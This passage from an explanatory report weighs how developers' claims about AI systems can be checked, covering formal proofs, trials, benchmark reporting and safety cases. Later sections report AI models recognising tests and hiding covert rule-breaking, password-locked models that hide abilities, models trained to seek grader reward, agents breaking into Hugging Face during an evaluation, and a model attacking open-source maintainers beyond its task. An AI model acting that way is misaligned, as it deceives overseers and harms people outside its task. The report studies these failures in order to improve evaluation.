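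But the proof establishes only the formal statement, so someone has to check that the statement matches the claim. Szeider did this in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. He also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. So although the hypothesis is false, the proof would not support a company's claim to have a faster way to solve practical scheduling problems.

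The statement proved in the code differs from the paper's claim often enough to matter. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, examines OpenAI's October release of 722 papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. In one case, the paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from partway through the paper. A sign error also led to the retraction of three papers that had no Lean code, so a checked proof of one result does not guarantee that the same model's other results are correct.

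A Lean proof does not necessarily show that the written argument beside it is right, either. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's paper. The Lean proof alone can establish the theorem, but a reader who wants to rely on the written proof must check it separately.

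The checker can also be wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes a false "disproof" of a famous conjecture that someone produced with AI help in July. A programming mistake let it past Lean's kernel, and an unrelated mistake let it past an outdated version of a separate checker. A third checker had the same fault as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design. Lean's developers fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Lean now comes with four additional checkers, one of which its developers have proved consistent. Several independent mistakes would therefore have to coincide for a false proof to pass them all.

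The hospital can't ask for a proof that a summary contains everything a doctor needs, because nobody can write that requirement as a formal statement, but it can use the same approach for one narrow part of the job. Ordinary software can compare each summary with the allergy field in the patient's record and block any summary that leaves an entry out. This would catch the omission whichever model wrote the summary, but it would miss an allergy that appears only in a doctor's free text.

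### A randomised trial

A randomised trial can show what happens when people use a system in their work. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it, and helped them find suspicious areas. Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between the women explain a difference in the results.

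Radiologists using the software detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

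The researchers set out to show that the software did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. Their results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the top of the range is just below that limit. The range is wide because interval cancers are rare, with only about 175 among more than 100,000 women. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but the trial does not establish this because the range includes an increase.

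The trial is strong evidence for one way of using one product, Transpara version 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes other studies in which software was an additional reader alongside two radiologists. A clinic that wants to use Transpara that way cannot assume it will get the same results as the Swedish trial, because its radiologists would be doing a different job.

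Trials are also slow. The last women joined the Swedish trial in December 2022, and the main results appeared in January 2026. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in little more than a year, so a frontier model tested on this schedule would be replaced long before the results came out.

### Testing in the buyer's own setting

Of the mammography studies, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closest to a hospital's own trial. It tested one AI system on 115,973 cases from five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would have recalled more women for further tests (6.5% against 5.5%). Its performance held up at all five services, although their patients and procedures differed.

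That is encouraging for a sixth service, but the sample for predicting how the system would perform there is five services, not 115,973 cases. Even if the system performed badly at 45% of all services, there would be a 5% chance that it performed well at all five picked at random. The sixth service should still run its own test before relying on the system.

The hospital should also measure its doctors' current performance. Software that omits 1% of allergies could make patients safer if doctors who skim the full notes miss 2%, but it would make things worse if they miss almost none. The comparison also has to cover the time doctors save, which is presumably why the hospital wants the software.

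To detect later changes in the model or the notes, the hospital could check 100 new summaries of patients with allergies each month. If the omission rate had risen to 3%, the hospital would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one omission. At a rate of 1%, the chance would be only 63%, so the hospital should combine the results over several months. It should also repeat the full test whenever the vendor announces a new version.

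### Why no test covers every use

The hospital can list what it will use the software for, but OpenAI cannot list every use of ChatGPT, because people use it for everything from tax questions to programming and find new uses as it improves. Without a full list, nobody can draw a representative sample of those uses.

Testing a random sample of real requests avoids the need for a list of uses, but it can hide poor performance in rare ones. If a developer tests 30,000 requests and finds no failures, that supports a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 overall. But a use that accounts for one request in 1,000 would appear only about 30 times in the sample, and 30 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 10%. Showing fewer than one failure in 10,000 for each of 1,000 uses would take 30 million trials without a failure, and someone competent would have to judge each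 one.

A developer could avoid most of that work if measurements of a few general abilities accurately predicted performance on every use, including tasks unlike the ones in the test. Kearns's results were inconclusive even for puzzles from a single collection. Proofs and randomised trials cannot replace that work either, because most uses have no formal definition of success, and a trial of one use does not show how the system performs in another.

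Developers can still make claims about specific uses, which others can check. For example, a hospital with a few hundred suitable files can test the claim that a named version of a model omits recorded allergies from fewer than 1% of ward summaries. If a developer claims only that its model is "expert-level in medicine", the hospital cannot tell what would count as a failure.

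## Do developers' published capability results show what they claim?

Developers often make capability claims more specific than "expert-level in medicine", usually by publishing a benchmark score in a launch announcement or system card. To rely on such a score, a buyer needs to know how the developer ran the test and whether anyone else got the same result.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) looked for this information in about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks as of June 2026. Most come from a growing community database that combines developers' reports, outsiders' tests and leaderboards (public rankings of models).

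### Can anyone repeat the tests?

| Finding | What Reuel and colleagues counted |
|---|---|
| 96.5% of entries lack a basic setting | 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a scoring rule. An entry needs a temperature and a maximum answer length, and tests of AI agents need three more fields |
| The median benchmark's documentation is 10.7% complete | The share of 28 descriptive fields filled in for each of the 635 benchmarks |
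| 98.2% of results come from one party only | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| 51.9% of groups disagree | 181 groups in which several organisations scored the same model on the same measure. A group disagrees if its scores differ by more than 5% of the scale |

Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of each token. A model that reaches the maximum length before giving its answer usually gets no credit. Someone who repeats a test with different settings may therefore get a different score from the same model. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of entries and the temperature from 93.9%.

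Developers' own reports appeared less complete than outsiders' reports. The database had results from both groups for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries included none.

However, Reuel and colleagues counted a setting as missing whenever its field in the database was blank. A developer may have reported the temperature in an appendix that nobody copied into the database, and a count of exactly zero across 180 pairs makes it plausible that people copied only the scores. The figures therefore show that people who rely on the database can't repeat the tests, but not that developers never published the settings.

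The documentation figure is the weakest of the four. A score of 10.7% means that three of 28 fields were filled in. Most of the other fields come from descriptions that a language model compiles from published material. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had such a description, so the median benchmark did not. Among the benchmarks used to test OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest were 11% complete. A benchmark with a long, careful paper could still score 10.7% if a language model had not compiled a description from that paper.

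The third finding is that 98.2% of results come from a single party, which is usually an outsider rather than the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on benchmarks for agents, 12.5% on general benchmarks and 0.8% on safety benchmarks. For GPT-5, outsiders supplied 186 of the 213 results. Tests that one organisation ran and nobody repeated are therefore a more common problem than developers marking their own work.

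When several organisations do report a result for the same model and benchmark, the differences can be large. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. But the 5% threshold doesn't allow for chance, which can easily move the score on a small test by more than that. Some of the results being compared may also be for different benchmarks or models. The software that matched names across sources identified the right benchmark in only 77.4% of a sample. Two organisations reported scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on the same benchmark, but they may have tested different models, since Llama 3.2 is a family that ranges from 1 billion to 90 billion parameters.

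The 51.9% is therefore a rough figure from a small and unusual set of results. It is still a good reason not to choose between two models based on a gap of a few points when different organisations tested them.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Even a test that anyone could repeat can mislead if a developer takes it many times and publishes only the best result. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) explains that a user types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The votes determine each model's rating. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of its match-ups.

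*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Chatbot Arena leaderboard let a small group of companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own models and found that a developer could gain an advantage even by submitting identical versions.

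The size of the advantage depends on how much the versions' scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten will average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 65. If luck in the voting causes the variation, the winner's lead will disappear as new votes come in. If the versions really differ, the developer has found one that people prefer, and its score is accurate. Companies allowed to enter only one version are at a disadvantage in both cases.

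The leaderboard's operators replied in 2025 that the simulation was flawed because it treated the best version's lead as luck. They said their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that they published scores only for models that developers released. Their objection to the simulation is reasonable for versions that differ, but it doesn't explain the gain from identical ones. The operators could remove the luck by basing each published rating only on votes cast after the developer had chosen its version. They could also publish how many versions each company tried.

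### Right once and right every time

Most published scores give the share of questions a model answers correctly on a single try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models answer correctly every time. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. They asked 18 models every question six times, without tools.

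From the six answers they calculated the chance that four tries would all be correct. If *c* of the six were right, that chance is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. A model with six right answers scores 100%, but one mistake reduces the score to 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the chance of 16 correct answers out of 16.

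| Model | One try | Four tries at one question, all correct | 16 tries across a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged only 85.8% when all 16 tries at a question had to be correct. Some drop is expected when more answers have to be correct. If mistakes fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their mistakes were concentrated on particular questions.

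Models with similar scores on the usual measure can therefore differ greatly in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind over 16 tries. Some of the gap came from Opus 5.5 declining to answer 1.6% of the time. Without those refusals, its score over 16 tries would have been 67.4%.

Slight changes to a question could greatly affect how often models failed it. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant at least once. That variant led to 78 failed tries, compared with 11 for the other three combined. A developer who tested only one of those three would have seen little sign of the problem.

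Scores also depend on how much reasoning a model does before answering, which many models let the user choose. Claude Sonnet 5.5's score over 16 tries rose from 35.3% at low effort to 67.6% at the highest, and Gemini 4 Carbon's rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. Reuel and colleagues did not include reasoning effort among their basic settings, so an entry could pass their check without reporting it.

These figures overstate how often the models fail at ordinary easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way. The questions were therefore chosen to be hard for models like the 18 tested, though not for most of those 18 specifically, since most came out after the researchers had finished writing.

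The results also don't show that the models are less reliable than people. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped any question that fewer than three of them solved. Even on the 136 remaining questions, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, and all four were right on 86 questions. The five best models were right more than 90.8% of the time on single tries. No person was asked the same question four times, so the study didn't measure how consistent people are.

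People and models made different mistakes. People were most accurate on questions about images, where models did worst, and 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. The nine best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues scored between 83% and 97% over 16 tries on text-only questions, and between 64% and 89% on questions that included an image. The hospital therefore has a reason to test scanned letters and photographed charts separately from typed notes.

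### Guessing

When a model can't reliably answer a question, it can respond with "I don't know" or a guess. A score that counts only correct answers gives a developer no reason to prefer "I don't know", because it scores zero, just as a wrong answer does, while a guess is sometimes right.

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing separately, with a test called AA-Omniscience. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, the test measures the share to which the model gave a wrong answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

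The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which sounds like the share of all answers that are false. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. With a guessing rate of 59%, the first answers 236 of the remaining 400 wrongly and declines to answer 164. With a rate of 4%, the second answers 16 wrongly and declines 384. Both have an accuracy of 60%, but a doctor who can't check every answer would be much safer with the second.

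GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model on easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, yet it had the highest guessing rate of these four, so a buyer can't infer one kind of reliability from another. The hospital could test for guessing directly by including files with a blank allergy field and checking whether the model leaves the gap in its summary or writes that the patient has no allergies.

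### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections in November 2026 gave outsiders a chance to test chatbots on questions with definite answers and real consequences. That April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) argued that AI models could help democracy if they answered questions about candidates and voting accurately and impartially. In Anthropic's tests on 600 election-related prompts, half harmful and half legitimate, Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 100% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

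An outside study in October, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, gave a very different impression. It tested seven AI products with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported that 13.9% of answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

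Both sets of results can be correct. Anthropic measured whether Claude complied with legitimate requests and refused harmful ones, such as writing election misinformation. A model could pass that test and still give the wrong registration deadline. Anthropic also tested its models months earlier, before deadlines and candidate lists were final. A reader who took "100% appropriate" to mean "accurate" would have misunderstood what the test measured, which is an error about construct validity, although Anthropic had described what it measured.

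McQue (2026) covered the study for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the API with the website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers on elections.

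OpenAI was replying to a separate test by NPR, in which reporters asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but four produced lists after two or three further prompts, some of which said that the user was in a hurry. OpenAI said that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That's a fair point about how often the problem occurs, but a few counterexamples can disprove a company's claim that its product won't recommend candidates.

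How much the errors matter also depends on when people ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in a sample week were about elections or voting. Its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports a share of more than 5% on Election Day. A full-year average would give these questions little weight, even though a voter who gets a wrong answer on Election Day may have no time to correct it.

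The nonprofit's figures also call for some caution, since it released them in an interim report and planned to publish its full methods after the election. But other tests also found frequent errors. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicised partnerships with outside groups to supply trusted election data, but these did not prevent the errors.

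Chatbots did better on another political task. When reporters for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) asked about false stories spread by foreign governments, the chatbots debunked them about three-quarters of the time. An expert told NPR that a teacher would be ecstatic if students did as well with a search engine. Whether a 25% error rate is good depends on what people would otherwise use, and the October voting study did not measure how often voters end up with wrong answers when they use a search engine.

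### Where outside tests confirm the ability

Independent tests often support developers' claims that their models have become very capable. Forecasting is a particularly good example because nobody knows the answers when the test begins, so they can't be in the training data or found online. The organisers also put the same questions to people, a comparison that the voting study lacked.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places. No AI had won the contest before, as the news agency AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

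Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports a separate comparison between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots, on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points. This is strong evidence that AI systems can forecast about as well as skilled professionals. It is weaker evidence about any single bot, because a team's combined forecast can cancel out its members' mistakes.

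Outside tests tend to confirm that a model can do a task more readily than they confirm how often it will succeed, partly because one properly checked success is enough to show that the task is within the model's reach. This is true however many attempts failed first, and even if the developer picked the best of ten versions, as long as nobody supplied the answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, even the weakest of the 18 models almost always got at least one of 16 tries right, so a developer could truthfully say that any of them can handle these tasks.

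A success rate depends on every attempt, including the ones the developer left out. It also depends on the settings, the wording of the questions and the mix of cases, which published results often omit. Claims about reliability are therefore poorly supported at present, even for models whose abilities are beyond dispute. Rankings of closely matched models are also poorly supported, since a difference of a few points can come from luck or a different setting.

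The hospital can use Kelly and colleagues' method in its own trial. It could run the software four times on each patient's file, then reorder the notes or replace "penicillin" with "PCN" and run it again. If the software mentions an allergy in only three of four runs, a trial with one run per file has a 75% chance of missing the problem in that file.

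## Can developers show that their systems are safe?

One properly checked success proves that a model can do something, but showing that a model is safe often means proving a negative, such as that it can't help a novice make a biological weapon or won't sabotage the company that runs it. No single test result can prove that, so developers combine many results into an argument. They publish these arguments in system cards, risk reports and, occasionally, safety cases.

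### Three kinds of document

A system card covers one model, or a few closely related ones, at release. In the safety chapters, the developer describes its search for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, compares the findings with the risk levels in its safety framework, and argues that its safeguards are strong enough for what it found.

A risk report covers all of a developer's models at a given date, including those that only its staff can use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes the position on 15 July, when the company's most capable model was an unreleased one called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were already using it heavily to write software and generate training data. A system card would not have covered Model 2, because Anthropic had not released it.

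A safety case starts from the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks that claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence, so a critic can point to any step that fails. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms.

| Document | What it covers | What it argues | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model at release | The safeguards are strong enough for the dangers that tests found | A danger that the tests missed, or a safeguard that fails |
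| Risk report | A developer's models at a given date | The remaining risk from all of them is at a stated level | A kind of harm that the report left out |
| Safety case | One system in one stated use | The system is safe enough because every supporting claim holds | A false claim on which others depend |

Some documents belong to more than one type. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice version of the later risk reports and came close to being a safety case. It concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

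*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments by what they rely on. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a given harm, that outside controls would prevent it, or that the model would reliably behave well even though it could cause the harm. A developer might one day also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust. Inability is the simplest argument because it holds whatever the model's tendencies and however poor the safeguards, but it stops working as models become more capable.

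### From a test result to a release

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it could no longer argue that its model was unable to cause harm. The company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

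Several tests bore on that question. The security company Irregular compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real software and hardware, easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Real software and hardware, medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Real software and hardware, hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
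| Real software and hardware, elite challenges | 0% | 0% |
| Complete simulated attacks | 27% | 59% |

The difficulty labels may not mean much, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. But GPT-6 Astra was clearly better at hacking. No score on these tests corresponds to "many" well-protected systems, so the table cannot show whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and someone at OpenAI had to judge that.

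OpenAI was cautious before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It said that its preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level, so it expanded its testing of safeguards and security controls to suit a model with those abilities. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that the company then released the model as its first to reach the threshold. By then it had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public hacking benchmark, and had found new exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself.

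The argument for release thus depended on controls and the model's good behaviour. OpenAI described the new model as careful and respectful of the limits of its tasks. Gooding points out that independent tests found it sometimes went beyond those limits, and in some tests it attempted attacks on the volunteers who maintain widely used software. These cases weaken the argument for release, though they don't show how often the model behaves this way.

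Showing that the controls work also requires evidence of absence, because the developer has to show that nobody will find a way round them. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to defeat a safeguard and all of them fail. The true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3%, in which case about 300 of 100,000 similar attempts by outsiders would succeed. Real attackers also try methods that the testers never thought of and share the ones that work.

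A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it.

### Proving that an ability is present

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later published strong evidence that OpenAI's rating was right. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes the models' attacks on a simulated company network. AISI had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models took control of it without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

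For this test, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Nobody was defending the network, and AISI says that its simulated networks generally also lack defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. The test therefore doesn't show that either model could get past a bank's security team, but it does rule out the argument that these models are safe because they are incapable of a complex attack.

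GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the same network. Its failure is much weaker evidence of inability than a success would be of ability, because the model may simply have needed more attempts, better tools or different instructions.

### A trial that found no effect

A randomised trial of AI help with biology shows how hard it is to interpret a negative result, even from a careful study. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly gave some of them access to AI models from mid-2025 and let the others use only ordinary internet sources. Both groups then attempted a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. This is far closer to the actual danger than a multiple-choice test, since a model may answer questions about a procedure well and still fail to help a beginner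 carry it out.

The models made no significant difference. Four of 77 people with AI help completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%). But with only nine completions, the trial could have missed a substantial effect. A rough 95% range for the difference is from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group. A 6-point gain would nearly double the completion rate.

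Other results from the trial lean slightly towards an effect. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help could therefore have reduced success, made no difference or more than doubled it.

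The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. The models may still have given novices some help, and they might have helped people with training. The models of December 2026 are considerably more capable, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with them to find out whether the result still holds.

### Getting a model to do its best

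A model's failure on a test is informative only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to succeed. They have to choose its instructions, tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts, a process evaluators call elicitation. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is.

An earlier AISI test shows how much the number of attempts matters. It used a simulated network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of them, and did so in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester who made one attempt would have had a 70% chance of seeing it fail. A tester who made three attempts would still have had a 34% chance of seeing it fail every time.

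The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not complete the attack in any of its ten or so attempts. But no successes in ten attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%, almost as high as the rate AISI measured for Mythos Preview. AISI therefore also counted completed steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, which is half of the attack.

AISI let these models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A developer with less time or money might stop much sooner, and a longer attempt can only get further. Reasoning effort also affects the results, as it did in *Humanity's First Exam*.

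Testers can search more thoroughly for a model's abilities by training it on the task. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made models that performed well only when a prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring out the hidden ability without the password. This suggests that a serious effort can uncover much of what an ordinary test misses. But the researchers knew that the ability was there and could check whether they had recovered all of it, while an evaluator who finds nothing can't check whether an ability was missed.

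### Models that recognise a test

Another problem with behavioural tests is that a model may act differently when its surroundings look like a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule or withholds something and hides that it has done so. After they trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception, its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

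The researchers could not rule out that part of this large improvement after training came from the models suspecting they were being tested. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour.

Tests can provide much less evidence of safety when a model recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary sessions but never when it recognises a test, and a developer runs 300 tests. If the model recognises none of them, the chance that all 300 will be clean is only 0.2%. If it recognises 90% of them, only the other 30 can reveal misbehaviour, and the chance of a clean record rises to 55%.

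Developers look for remarks about testing in a model's reasoning, but a model can respond to cues that it is being tested without mentioning them. In a July 2026 study of its models in simulated deployments, Anthropic found signs of test recognition in some runs. It chose its main examples from runs without remarks about testing, but said this was "far from enough" to rule out subtler forms of recognition.

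The problem has already affected a published safety argument. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that test recognition might have weakened the company's assessment of the model's behaviour. The assessment had also missed some low-severity misbehaviour. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but disputed parts of the reasoning.

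### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, a model can raise its score by doing the task well, or by learning to work out what the grader (a program or a person) rewards and providing that. Both produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards exactly what the developer wants.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., July 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its users and developers. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one action while its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions chose the action the grader would reward more often than earlier ones did.

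The experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can push a model toward this behavior. The run had no safety training, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's released models behave this way. A model that did would probably do well on any safety test that resembled its training, but its score would be weak evidence of how it behaves with users when nothing is grading it.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that advanced agents can also have this habit. OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

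A developer can try to detect grader-pleasing by reading the model's reasoning, but training can affect the reasoning too. If graders see the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report, has a section on how often Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this kind of pressure.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a similar complaint about the benchmarks that companies use to measure whether their models behave as intended. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to game these benchmarks. A developer can reduce this danger by keeping some tests entirely out of training, but this won't undo a general tendency to look for whatever a grader rewards.

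### Tests that no longer separate safe from unsafe

A test can't help rule out danger once every new model gets close to full marks, because it no longer distinguishes a moderately capable model from a very dangerous one. ExploitBench, for example, can no longer measure progress beyond GPT-6 Astra. A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. Both of OpenAI's models scored zero on Irregular's elite challenges, so the results don't show how close either was to solving one.

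Anthropic has run into this problem with automated research, the risk that models will speed up AI development so much that people can't keep it safe. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company's best task-based tests of this ability have saturated, because its models score too highly for the tests to be informative. Anthropic therefore has to judge how fast its research is moving. Its warning threshold is twice the pace of progress before AI began to speed it up. Nobody can observe what the pace would have been without AI, so the company has to estimate it.

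METR has twice reviewed how well Anthropic supports its conclusions on this risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its rating of the risk as very low. In August, Anthropic rated the risk low and said that it had not reached the threshold, though SiliconANGLE quotes the company as being "less confident" in that assessment.

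METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

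The company and its reviewer agreed on the level of danger but disagreed about whether it should already have triggered a warning. They could have settled this by checking a test score if they'd had a test that still worked.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

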